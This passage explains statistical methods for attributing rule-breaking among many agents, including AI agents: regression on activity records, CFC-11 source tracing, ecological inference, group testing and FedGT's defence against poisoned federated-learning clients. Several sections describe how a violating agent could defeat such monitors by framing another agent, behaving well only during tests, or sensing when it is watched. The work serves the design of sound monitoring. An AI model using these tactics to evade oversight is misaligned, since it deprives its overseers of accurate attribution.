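Sometimes there is no outside observer, and the agents themselves must work out and agree on who deviated. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (Berwanger and Ramanujam, 2017) gives the example of a network in which each node either beeps or stays silent in every round. A silent node can hear whether any of its neighbours beeped, but not which ones or how many, so it receives only an aggregate signal.

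For the other nodes to agree on who deviated, at least two nodes must witness the deviation, and the news must be able to reach every other node by two routes that share no nodes. If the deviator can also lie, a single witness is not enough, because the others can't tell whether the accused node deviated or the witness accused it falsely. A single route is not enough either, because it might run through the deviator. A chain of nodes doesn't meet these conditions, since one bad node in the middle can cut off everyone beyond it. A ring does, although meeting the conditions does not guarantee that the nodes can identify a deviator.

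Berwanger and Ramanujam also asked whether a computer could determine, for any such system, whether the agents have a strategy that always exposes a deviator. If the agents can always see the system's overall state and only each other's actions are hidden, an algorithm can decide this and construct the strategy if there is one. If the state can also be hidden, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Designers may still be able to solve it for a particular system, but they can't count on a general tool.

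### Working out moves that nobody saw

A monitor with partial records can sometimes deduce what is missing. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes three robots that move between six offices through corridors, only some of which have cameras. A robot must not move into an office that another robot occupies at the start of the move. The monitor knows the map and that robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in office D and robot 3 in office E.

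In the first step, a camera records only robot 1, moving from A to B. In the second step, a camera records robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from E to A in the first step, which broke the rule because robot 1 occupied A when that step began. No camera records robot 2, but the corridors from D lead only to A and E, which were both occupied, so the monitor can tell that robot 2 broke the rule but not which corridor it took.

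Criado and Such tested this reasoning in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. With cameras in 40% of corridors, a monitor that used only the moves it observed detected 31% of violations. A monitor that also inferred unseen moves identified the forbidden move in 40% of cases, and in another 12% it showed that a robot had broken the rule but not which move broke it. These results come from a fast method that works out each robot's options separately. A full search through every combination of moves did about equally well in small buildings but was too slow for most large ones. With no cameras, neither monitor detected any violations.

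The inference works because the robots' different positions limit where each could have gone. Unlike a statistical test with a 5% false positive rate, it produces no false accusations as long as the monitor's map of the building is right. But if the map were missing a corridor from D to an empty office, robot 2 might have used that corridor, and the monitor would wrongly accuse robot 2 while treating the case as certain.

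## Attribution from differences in who was active and where

If different agents are active on different days, a record of who was active each day can narrow down who caused a bad total, much as the robots' positions narrowed down their unseen moves.

Take three agents, A, B and C, whose honest use never varies. On Monday only A and B are active, and the total is 10 units too high. On Tuesday only B and C are active, and it is again 10 units too high. Perhaps B took 10 extra units on both days, or perhaps A took them on Monday and C on Tuesday. On Wednesday only A and C are active, and the total is normal. If each agent has the same excess whenever it is active, the three days give three equations:

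$$a + b = 10, \qquad b + c = 10, \qquad a + c = 0$$

The only solution is $a = 0$, $b = 10$, $c = 0$, so B is the violator.

Mathematicians call this an *inverse problem*, because it works backwards from combined effects to their individual causes. When honest use varies, no set of excesses fits every day's total exactly. The monitor then uses *regression* to find the excesses that best fit all the totals.

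### A hundred agents on random schedules

Suppose each of the hundred agents in the running example is active on a random half of days. It behaves as before on those days and uses nothing on the others. Each evening, the monitor takes the total and subtracts 10 units, the honest average, for each active agent. About 50 agents are active on a typical day, and each one's use has a standard deviation of 1, so honest variation gives the remainder a variance of about 50.

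To estimate one agent's excess, the monitor compares the average remainder on days when that agent was active with the average on days when it was not. After $T$ days, each average covers about $T/2$ days and has a variance of $50/(T/2)$, or $100/T$. The standard error of the difference, meaning its typical error, is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{T} + \frac{100}{T}} = \sqrt{\frac{200}{T}}$$

After 32 days this is 2.5 units. The violator's true excess of 10 is four times as large.

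This shortcut is applied to one agent at a time and assumes there is only one violator. Even with one violator, the extra units are split unevenly between an innocent agent's active and inactive days, which raises the standard error for innocent agents to about 3.1. With 99 innocent agents, one will sometimes get a higher estimate than the violator by chance. Picking the agent with the highest estimate finds the violator about 85% of the time after 32 days and more than 99% of the time after 64.

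The comparison also removes most of the error caused by a wrong baseline. If honest agents actually use 10.2 units, the daily remainder is about 10 units too high, which is as much as the violation adds. But it is too high by about the same amount whether or not a particular agent is active, so the error in that agent's estimated excess is typically about 0.2 units.

The shortcut is much less reliable when there are several violators, because each one's excess adds noise to the estimates for the others. With ten violators, the standard error for each is about 5.9 units after 32 days, so an excess of 10 no longer stands out clearly. A full regression avoids this by estimating all hundred excesses together, but it needs at least 100 days to have a unique solution and about 133 days to reduce the standard error to 2.5. If the monitor then flags every agent whose estimate is above 5, it misses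 about 2% of violators and flags about 2% of innocent agents. Methods that assume violators are rare can work with fewer days.

### What defeats the regression

If agents 37 and 38 always start and stop together, the monitor can estimate their combined excess but cannot divide it between them, so the identifiability condition fails for that pair. If their schedules are merely similar, the monitor can tell them apart, but it takes longer, because days when both agents are active, or neither is, provide no evidence about which of the two is guilty. Random schedules differ on half of all days. If the schedules differ on only one day in 20, telling the agents apart takes ten times as long. Similar schedules are common, since most office software runs on working days.

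A violator that knows the others' schedules can also frame one of them. Suppose agent 37 takes 20 extra units, but only on days when agent 12 is active too. Agent 37's average excess over all its active days is still 10. The total is high exactly when both agents are active, as it would be if agent 12 were the violator and took extra units only on days when agent 37 was active. The regression gives each of them an excess of about 10, however many days of data the monitor collects.

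Another problem is *confounding*, in which something else that affects the total tends to coincide with an agent's activity. If a backup job uses 10 units on the days when agent 7 runs, because one team schedules both, the regression will attribute those units to agent 7. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. The monitor could include the backup job in the regression, but only if it knows about the job and has data from days when only one of the two ran.

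Randomised schedules help with all three problems. If the monitor tosses a coin for each agent every morning to decide whether it will be active, no two agents share the same schedule for long, and the backup job is as likely to fall on agent 7's inactive days as on its active ones. The job then adds noise without making agent 7 look worse than any other agent. If the agents also cannot find out who else is active, a violator cannot time its violations to match another agent's schedule.

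The drawback is that half the agents are idle. Resting each agent on a random one day in ten reduces the idle time, but reaching a standard error of 2.5 then takes about 160 days instead of 32. Randomisation also does not show why the total rises when an agent is active. If agent 7 legitimately passes work to the others, their use goes up on its active days, and the regression attributes the increase to agent 7 even though it used only its own 10 units.

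### Tracing a banned gas

Atmospheric scientists can use the wind as a kind of activity record, because a monitoring station receives air from different places on different days and factories cannot control the wind's direction.

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, countries agreed to end production by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leak should shrink as the stock runs down, so scientists expected the concentration in the atmosphere to fall faster and faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated that emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to about 67,000 in 2014–2016,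 an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

In more detailed simulations, changes in air circulation accounted for up to half of that increase, so part of it may not have been real. Circulation could not explain all of it, because simulated concentrations fell faster than measured concentrations when emissions stayed constant. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and in the simulations it grew only when emissions rose. Montzka and colleagues considered faster leakage from old foam unlikely, since the share of the stored gas escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years. They concluded that somebody was probably making the gas without reporting it.

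The first evidence of where the CFC-11 was coming from emerged at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. Every autumn since 2009, the levels of several industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together there. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

A second team used two stations much closer to the suspected source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. For each measurement, the researchers ran a computer model that used weather data to simulate how pollution had travelled to the station. Their calculation has the same basic form as the regression on an activity record:

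$$y_t = b_t + h_{t1}e_1 + h_{t2}e_2 + \dots + h_{tR}e_R + \text{error}$$

Here $y_t$ is the concentration at time $t$, $b_t$ is the background level in clean air, and $e_r$ is the unknown emission rate of region $r$. The number $h_{tr}$, from the transport model, is how much one unit of emissions from region $r$ would raise $y_t$. It is large for regions upwind of the station and close to zero for the rest. The researchers then look for the emission rates that best reproduce the measurements. An error in the simulated winds can attribute emissions to the wrong region, much as an error in an activity record can shift blame to the wrong agent.

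Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* puts the increase in emissions from eastern China at around 7,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, or roughly 40% to 60% of the global rise. The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests. A later factsheet from NOAA, the US atmospheric agency (2021), gives the regional increase as 7,000 plus or minus 4,000 tonnes, and the global increase as 13,000 plus or minus 7,000. Nobody has located the rest, because there are too few stations. A region whose air never reaches a station is like an agent that is never active on the days the monitor reads the meter.

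The atmospheric study identified a region but no firms, and University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledges that it could not determine which industry was responsible. Investigators on the ground found the firms, starting before the regional study came out. By June 2018, a month after the global finding, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) and the New York Times had pointed to eight factories in China, according to UN Environment (2018). In July, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using the gas, and argued from talks with executives that this was common practice in the foam industry.

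Official inspections found much less than the campaigners reported. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that China's environment ministry checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten. The ministry also destroyed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* describes a separate check of 19 foam companies, in which the authorities found no CFCs at 12 and CFC-11 at one, and were still investigating the other six. The gap is not surprising. The undercover investigators looked for companies willing to talk, so their 18 cases do not show how common the practice was, and the inspectors arrived after months of publicity, when firms had had time to stop.

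China later brought its first prosecution for using the gas, against Minghe Insulation Materials. The company had used 850 tonnes over three years, according to EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. That averages about 280 tonnes a year, less than 1% of the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes that EIA estimates are produced illegally each year. EIA also noted that the production sites found so far could not account for the estimated total.

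Emissions nevertheless fell quickly. These are the NOAA figures, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | Global emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise (2008–2012) | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| During the rise (from 2014 to 2017 or 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global fall. Global emissions in 2019 may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without illegal production.

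The amount of illegal production remains in dispute. In *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) modelled leakage from old products in more detail, allowing for differences in how long buildings and appliances last. Without any unreported production, their model gave emissions of 43,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2018 (range 26,000 to 56,000), while atmospheric measurements indicate about 69,000. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated unreported production, and they may well be right. But old foam alone is a poor explanation for the whole episode, because leakage should change gradually and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals, the raw material for CFC-11 and another that is usually a by-product of making it, also rose and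 fell in a similar way.

More stations would help locate the remaining sources. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's members discussed adding some, particularly in the Global South, in Kigali in November 2026, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. The members were also dealing with a similar gap between the reported and observed emissions of another gas, HFC-23.

### Electricity theft on one street

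Electricity companies can look for theft by metering both a transformer and each home it supplies. Some energy is lost as heat in the wires. If the transformer delivers more energy than the homes' metered use plus this loss, somebody is probably taking electricity without paying, or a meter is faulty.

To find out which home is responsible, the company can use the home meters' readings as an activity record. If someone has altered a meter to record only half of what the home uses, then for every kilowatt-hour it records, the gap between the transformer's reading and the homes' total grows by one kilowatt-hour. A regression of the gap on all 50 home readings should therefore give that home a coefficient of about 1 and every honest home a coefficient of about 0.

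How well this works depends on how much of a home's use the meter misses. Suppose the company takes readings every half-hour, and each home's reading varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 kilowatt-hours. Suppose also that measurement errors and unpredictable losses give the gap a standard deviation of 0.5 kilowatt-hours. After a week, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.1. The coefficient for a meter that misses half the home's use is then ten standard errors from zero, so the company will almost certainly detect it. A meter that misses 10% has a coefficient of only 0.11. With a false positive rate of 5%, the company detects it about 30% of the time after one week and 77% after four. At either point, it also flags two or three honest homes on an average street.

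Attribution is harder on real streets because most people use more power in the evening. If this shared pattern accounts for half the variation in each home's readings, the company needs about twice as much data. Heat losses also cause confounding because they grow with the square of the current, so the gap widens at busy times even when nobody is stealing. A regression that assumes constant losses can wrongly attribute the wider gap to theft by the homes that use the most power at those times.

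Thieves can also run a cable around the meter. The stolen power then doesn't have to rise and fall with the home's recorded use, and may happen to follow a neighbour's instead. A thief who is not a customer has no meter, so the regression has no coefficient for them. The gap would still show that power was missing.

### From groups to individuals

Sometimes the monitor has totals for several groups and knows who belongs to each, but the groups never change. Social scientists call the attempt to work out individual behaviour from such data *ecological inference*. They developed it partly to estimate how different ethnic groups voted, because a secret ballot produces only a total for each polling district.

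Suppose three servers each host 100 agents, some built by team A and some by team B. Each server reports how many of its agents broke the rule, but not which ones.

| Server | Team A agents | Team B agents | Violators | Possible violators from team A | Possible violators from team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 20–30 | 0–10 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0–10 | 0–10 |
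| All | 150 | 150 | 60 | 20–60 | 0–40 |

Server 1 has 30 violators and only ten agents from team B, so at least 20 violators must come from team A. The same arithmetic over all three servers shows that between 13% and 40% of team A's agents broke the rule, and between 0% and 27% of team B's. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this *method of bounds* in 1953. If the counts are right, the true rates must lie within the bounds, but here the bounds are too wide to show which team broke the rule at a higher rate.

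A regression can give a much sharper answer, but only by assuming that each team breaks the rule at the same rate on every server. The violation rate rises steadily with team A's share of the server, and under this assumption, rates of 32.5% for team A and 7.5% for team B fit all three servers perfectly. The totals would be exactly the same if the two teams had equal rates on each server (30%, 20% and 10%), perhaps because server 1 is badly configured and leads agents from both teams to break the rule more often.

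Team B could even have the higher violation rate on every server. This would happen if all ten of its agents on server 1 were violators, and all 20 violators on server 2 and all ten violators on server 3 were also from team B. The servers with the most team A agents would still have the most violations. Concluding from these totals that team A's agents are more likely to break the rule would be the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among individuals.

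The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic real example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.53. Among individuals the correlation was about +0.12, so immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. They tended to settle in states where the native-born population was highly literate.

In 1997 the political scientist Gary King combined the bounds with a statistical model of how rates vary between groups. This can narrow the range considerably, but where the estimate falls within the bounds depends on the model's assumptions. The bounds are tighter when groups are less mixed. If server 1 hosted only agents from team A, its count would give their violation rate exactly. A monitor that can move agents between servers may therefore learn more by rearranging them than by analysing the same three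 totals again.

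## Group testing

A monitor who can choose which agents share a meter can find violators with far fewer measurements than there are agents. Robert Dorfman proposed this technique, *group testing*, in 1943 as a way to screen US Army conscripts for syphilis. Few conscripts had the disease, so most blood tests came back negative. Dorfman suggested mixing samples from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool with one test. If the result is positive, at least one of the men has syphilis, so the army would test each of them separately.

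The scheme works for rule-breaking too, provided the monitor can tell whether a pool contains a violator. A pool is *positive* if its test indicates at least one violator and *negative* if it indicates none. Suppose for now that the tests are never wrong. If each agent has probability $p$ of being a violator and each pool holds $s$ agents, the average number of tests per agent is

$$\frac{1}{s} + 1 - (1-p)^s$$

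The $1/s$ term is each agent's share of its pool's test. The rest of the expression is the probability that the pool is positive, in which case the agent needs its own test. With 1% violators and pools of 11, testing 1,000 agents takes about 196 tests on average, 91 on pools and 105 on individuals. A pool size of 11 minimizes the expected number of tests at that base rate.

Dorfman's scheme saves more tests when violators end up in the same pools. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the University of Cambridge pooled students' samples by "social bubble", usually about eight people (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, second edition, 2026). People in a bubble tend to infect one another, so the infections fall into fewer pools. If ten violators among 1,000 agents were all in one pool of 11, the monitor would need only 102 tests.

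### Splitting a positive pool

Testing everyone in a positive pool is wasteful if only one of them is a violator. The monitor can split the pool in half instead. Suppose a pool of 16 is positive because of agent 11:

1. Agents 1 to 8 test negative together, so there must be a violator among agents 9 to 16.
2. Agents 9 to 12 test positive.
3. Agents 9 and 10 test negative, so agent 11 or agent 12 is a violator.
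4. Agent 11 tests positive alone.

This takes four tests instead of 16. It does not clear agents 12 to 16, because the original pool could have contained more than one violator, but the monitor can test those five together.

To find ten violators among 1,000 agents, the monitor can start with pools of 64. Finding a violator in a positive pool takes six more tests, so each of the ten violators takes seven tests in total. A negative pool uses one test and clears 64 agents, so there can be only about 15 negative pools. The total is at most about 85 tests, less than half the number Dorfman's scheme needs. Frank Hwang published a refined version of this method in 1972.

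No method using yes-or-no tests could do much better. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten violators from 1,000 agents, and each must produce a different combination of test results for the monitor to tell them all apart. $T$ tests have $2^T$ possible combinations of results, so the monitor needs at least 78 tests, a minimum called the *information bound*. Accepting some risk of error saves very few tests. With 70 tests, the monitor would correctly identify all ten violators less than 0.5% of the time, according to a result that Aldridge and colleagues present.

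### Fixed overlapping pools

Splitting requires the monitor to wait for each result before choosing the next pool. If a test takes a week, 85 tests in sequence take more than a year and a half. The monitor can instead choose all the pools beforehand and put each agent in several of them.

In the running example, which has one violator among a hundred agents, seven pools are enough. The monitor writes each agent's number as seven binary digits, assigns one pool to each digit position, and puts the agent in the pools where its digit is 1. Agent 37 is 0100101, so it belongs to three pools. If those three are positive and the other four are negative, agent 37 is the violator.

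With more than one violator, the patterns overlap and can mislead the monitor. A *test matrix* records who is in which pool, with a row for each pool and a column for each agent. In this one, five pools cover ten agents, and each agent is in two pools:

| Pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
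| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest way to read the results is to clear everyone in a negative pool and flag everyone else. If agent 1 is the only violator, pools A and B are positive. The other three pools are negative, which clears all nine innocent agents.

Now suppose agents 1 and 2 are both violators. Pools A, B and C are positive, and the negative pools D and E clear everyone except agents 1, 2 and 5. The monitor therefore flags agent 5, which is innocent but shares pool B with agent 1 and pool C with agent 2. No analysis of these results could clear agent 5, because they would be the same if the violators were 1 and 5, 2 and 5, or all three.

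A more cautious monitor could flag an agent only if it is the sole uncleared member of a positive pool. *Group testing algorithms* (2013) introduced this method as *definite defectives*. With error-free tests, it never flags an innocent agent, but it can miss violators. Here it flags nobody, since each positive pool has two uncleared members. One more test, of agent 5 alone, would settle the case. A negative result would leave agent 1 as the only suspect in pool B and agent 2 as the only suspect in pool C.

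### The price of certainty

The clearing rule makes no mistakes with up to $k$ violators if the matrix is *$k$-disjunct*, meaning that for any $k$ agents, every other agent is in at least one pool that contains none of those $k$. The small matrix is 1-disjunct but not 2-disjunct, because each of agent 5's two pools contains agent 1 or agent 2.

William Kautz and Richard Singleton described one way to build a disjunct matrix in 1964. To handle up to ten violators among 1,000 agents, the monitor divides all the agents into 32 pools, and does this 11 times, so that no two agents share a pool more than once. Ten violators can contaminate at most ten of an innocent agent's 11 pools, so at least one of those pools tests negative, which shows that the agent is innocent. This design uses 352 tests. Aldridge and colleagues cite a bound showing that any 10-disjunct matrix for 1,000 agents needs at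 least 105.

A monitor that accepts a small chance of error needs fewer tests. Suppose it uses 200 pools and puts each agent in 14 of them at random. With ten violators, the clearing rule flags about 0.07 innocent agents on average. With 100 pools and each agent in seven, it flags about eight innocent agents along with the ten violators. The definite-defectives rule, with the same 100 pools, flags no innocent agents but misses about three violators.

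| Method for ten violators among 1,000 agents | Tests | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Test every agent | 1,000 | None |
| Fixed pools, 10-disjunct | 352 | None |
| Fixed random pools, clearing rule | 200 | 0.07 innocent agents flagged on average |
| Dorfman's scheme, pools of 11 | About 196 on average | None |
| Repeated splitting | At most about 85 | None |
| Information bound | 78 | |

In *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees*, McMorrow and Scarlett (2025) calculated how many fixed pools a monitor needs if it tolerates only one kind of error. Their results apply to very large populations in which violators are rare. A monitor that may miss a small share of violators but must not flag innocent agents needs only about as many tests as the information bound requires. One that may flag a few innocent agents but must not miss a violator can need up to 44% more. McMorrow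 and Scarlett give the tracing of illegal activity as a case where avoiding false accusations matters most, so the guarantee that needs fewer tests is also more useful to a monitor who intends to punish. The computing time of their method grows exponentially, while the definite-defectives rule is fast and gives a similar guarantee but can also need up to 44% more tests.

### Wrong results and diluted pools

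In the running example, testing a pool means metering its total use, and variation in honest agents' use can make the result wrong. A pool of 11 honest agents uses 110 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3. A violator adds 10 units. If the monitor calls the pool positive whenever it uses more than 115 units, a one-day test is wrong about 7% of the time, whether or not the pool contains a violator. Averaging use over four days cuts the error rate to about 0.1%.

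Larger pools dilute the violation, just as mixing one infected blood sample with many healthy ones can make the infection undetectable. The time required grows in proportion to the number of agents, so a pool of 64 needs about 23 days to reach the same accuracy. The seven binary pools have up to 50 members each. With 20 days of data on each, the chance that any of the seven results is wrong is less than 1%. Measuring them one after another would take 140 days, however, so the method with the fewest tests is not always the fastest.

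The clearing rule is particularly unreliable when tests can be wrong. If a violator is in ten pools and each test misses it 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one pool clears it. *Improved bounds for noisy group testing with constant tests per item* (2020) describes a more reliable rule, which clears an agent only if enough of its pools test negative. It works well only if each agent is in more pools. Suppose there are 450 pools, each agent is in 30, and 5% of results are wrong in either direction. An innocent agent will have about 15 negative results and a violator one or two. If the monitor clears everyone with at least seven, it misses fewer than 0.1% of violators and flags fewer than one innocent agent on average, but it needs nearly half as many tests as there are agents.

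Some pools react only when the number of violators reaches a threshold above one. If a server slows down only when two of its agents overuse it, testing agents one at a time will never reveal a violator. Identifying violators from such pools is called *threshold group testing*, which Peter Damaschke introduced in 2006. *Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing* (2026) presents an efficient way to find all the violators with high probability in large populations where they are rare. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (2026) shows that when violators are relatively common, a threshold above one can substantially reduce the number of fixed pools needed.

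### Pools that return a count or a sum

A test that counts the violators in a pool gives more information than one that only detects whether there are any. In the ten-agent matrix, with agents 1 and 2 as the violators, the count would be two for pool A, one each for B and C, and zero for D and E. Only agents 1 and 2 fit these counts, so the monitor no longer flags agent 5. With ten violators among 1,000 agents, each count can take 11 values, so the information bound falls from 78 tests to 23.

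*The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem* (Li, Sangwan and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways of finding violators from the counts in random pools. One scores each agent by how closely its membership of pools matches high counts, and the other looks for the set of violators that best fits all the counts. When the counts contain normally distributed errors, both methods need a number of tests within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. The monitor can also choose each pool after seeing the previous counts, and *Learning to Ask* (2025) trains a machine-learning model to make those choices.

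A meter measures total use, so the monitor can work out the number of violators from it only if they all take the same extra amount. If a pool is 20 units over, it may contain two violators who each took 10 or one who took 20. The monitor can still use the regression from the previous section, replacing activity on a given day with pool membership.

### Finding saboteurs in joint AI training

*Federated learning* lets several organisations, such as hospitals, train one AI model together without sharing their data. Each participant, or *client*, trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the contributions. But the server could reconstruct some of a client's data from its contribution. *Secure aggregation* prevents this with cryptography that shows the server only the sum of all contributions. The server then can't identify a client that is damaging the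 model, for example by training on deliberately mislabelled images.

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *FedGT*, apply group testing to this problem. Their system, FedGT, gives the server separate sums for small, overlapping groups of clients. An *assignment matrix*, which is another name for a test matrix, sets out the groups. Their smallest example has five clients and two groups:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

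Clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group, and clients 2, 3 and 5 form the other. The main experiments used 15 clients in eight groups of four, so each client was in about two groups on average. Xhemrishi and colleagues took the matrix that assigns clients to these groups from an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages that arrive with errors.

The server uses 100 images of its own to measure how well each group's combined model performs. It also reduces part of each model to a single number. Groups with the same number of malicious clients tend to have similar values on both measures, so the server clusters the groups by these two values. It labels the cluster with the best average performance negative and all the others positive.

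A decoder then calculates how likely each client is to be malicious, assuming each group's result has a 5% chance of being wrong. It estimates the number of malicious clients from the number of negative groups. One version of FedGT flags that many clients, starting with the most suspicious, and the other flags every client whose evidence passes a threshold. The server excludes the flagged clients and continues training with ordinary secure aggregation.

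In one experiment, malicious clients labelled pictures of horses as deer, and the server tested the groups once, in the fifth round of training. An earlier version of *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) gives the share of horses that the finished model mistook for deer:

| Malicious clients out of 15 | No defence | FedGT, estimated number | FedGT, threshold | All malicious clients removed |
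|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 18.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

The threshold version almost completely stopped the attack, but partly by excluding honest clients. With five malicious clients, the model's overall accuracy was 76.5%. It was 78.1% with no defence and 80.5% when the server removed only the malicious clients.

FedGT was much worse at identifying the malicious clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues report a score equal to half the share of all clients that the server misclassified, so the figures here are twice their scores. For attacks on one type of image, across three sets of images, the version that flags the estimated number of clients misclassified an average of 16% to 18%, or two to three of the 15, and the threshold version misclassified 21% to 40%, or three to six. For attacks on all types of image, the shares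 were 12% to 14% and 17% to 23%. The score does not separate misses from false alarms.

The score depends heavily on the number of malicious clients. In a separate calculation for the threshold version, it was 0 with one malicious client, about 7% with three, 14% with four and 15% with five. A server that flagged nobody would score 13% with four and 17% with five, so by this measure FedGT did only about as well as flagging nobody in those cases. This is because of the information bound. Eight yes-or-no results have 256 combinations, but there are 3,003 ways to choose five clients from 15, so even with error-free tests, no decoder could identify all five more than about 9% of the time.

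FedGT also fails if every group contains a malicious client. With error-free tests, all eight results would be positive and the server would flag all 15 clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose a matrix for which this happens at most 20% of the time with five malicious clients. The test in their experiments would instead clear some malicious clients, because it always labels the best-performing cluster negative, even if every group in it contains a malicious client.

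Honest clients with unusual data also cause errors, so a hospital that treats unusual patients could lose its place in a project. In an experiment on images of skin lesions, some honest clients had a very different mix of images from the rest, and 19.5% of the group tests were wrong. With five malicious clients labelling melanomas as harmless moles, the threshold version cut the share of melanomas mistaken for moles from 38.7% to 17.7%, lower than the 20.0% the server achieved by removing only the malicious clients. But average accuracy across the types of lesion fell from 60.3% with no defence to 54.9%.

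The clients also give up some privacy. Combining the sums of overlapping groups can reveal more than each sum does separately. For example, if one group contains clients 1, 2 and 3 and another contains only 1 and 2, subtracting the sums reveals client 3's contribution. The 15-client matrix prevents this because no combination of its sums isolates fewer than four clients. Each client therefore has the same privacy as under secure aggregation with four clients instead of 15.

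Xhemrishi and colleagues also tested 30 clients in 12 groups of six. When six malicious clients mislabelled one type of image, the threshold version did nearly as well as removing exactly those six. But the decoder's computation grows exponentially with the number of groups, so it is impractical for thousands of clients.

A later system, *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), puts clients in new groups of three every round and gives all three a bad mark if their combined contribution harms the model. It removes clients with too many bad marks. In experiments, it located more than 95% of malicious clients and flagged at most 5% of honest ones. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes PEAR, which uses no groups. PEAR compares encrypted contributions with one another and weights them by their similarity.

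### When the assumptions fail

Group testing saves little when violators are common. If 10% of agents are violators, the best pool size for Dorfman's scheme is four, and checking 1,000 agents takes about 594 tests. At 30%, it takes about 990. Splitting doesn't solve this problem. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that if at least 36.9% of agents are violators, no method that is always right can guarantee fewer tests than checking each agent individually.

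A fixed design can also fail if the monitor underestimates the number of violators. The 352-pool design, which makes no mistakes with ten violators among 1,000 agents, would wrongly flag about 560 of the 900 innocent agents if there were 100 violators. The monitor could tell that the estimate was too low, because about 96% of the pools would be positive, compared with at most 31% if there were ten or fewer violators.

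The monitor must also be able to form the pools and measure them separately. A company can usually decide which AI agents run on which server, but a fisheries service cannot send chosen boats to chosen grounds each week. Even with AI agents, the company may have to measure overlapping pools at different times, because an agent normally runs on one server at a time. The 352-pool design suits this situation because a company with 32 metered servers only has to rearrange its agents 11 times.

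That takes time, and it works only if the violators keep breaking the rule throughout. In the 352-pool design, a violator escapes if it behaves honestly in a single round in which the rest of its pool is innocent. Zhao and colleagues assume that malicious clients misbehave in every round. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and always misbehave, a malicious client's group gets a bad mark every time and an honest client's group gets one 36% of the time. If each malicious client misbehaves in a random tenth of the rounds, the rates fall to about 14% and 4%, and the server needs many more rounds to tell the clients apart.

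If an agent changes its behaviour between tests, the monitor can also accuse an innocent agent. Suppose a pool of 16 tests positive because of agent 3, which then starts obeying the rule. Agents 1 to 8 now test negative, so the monitor searches agents 9 to 16. Agents 9 to 12 test negative, then 13 and 14, then 15. The monitor concludes by elimination that agent 16 is the violator, although only the first test included it. Testing agent 16 alone before accusing it would reveal the mistake, but not that agent 3 was responsible.

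The assumption of constant behaviour is more reasonable for the attacks that Xhemrishi and colleagues mainly studied, in which somebody corrupts a client's data before training starts. But their server tested the groups only once, so a client that behaved well in that round and sabotaged the model later would escape detection. They suggest that the server could repeat the test in every round, which would require more communication. Cox, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Adversarial Testing*, study a similar problem with people who may cheat in exams. Their method calculates which groups to test again and what security measures to use. A monitor of AI agents could likewise retest suspicious pools without announcing it, or keep pool membership secret so that a violator cannot tell when it is being watched more closely.

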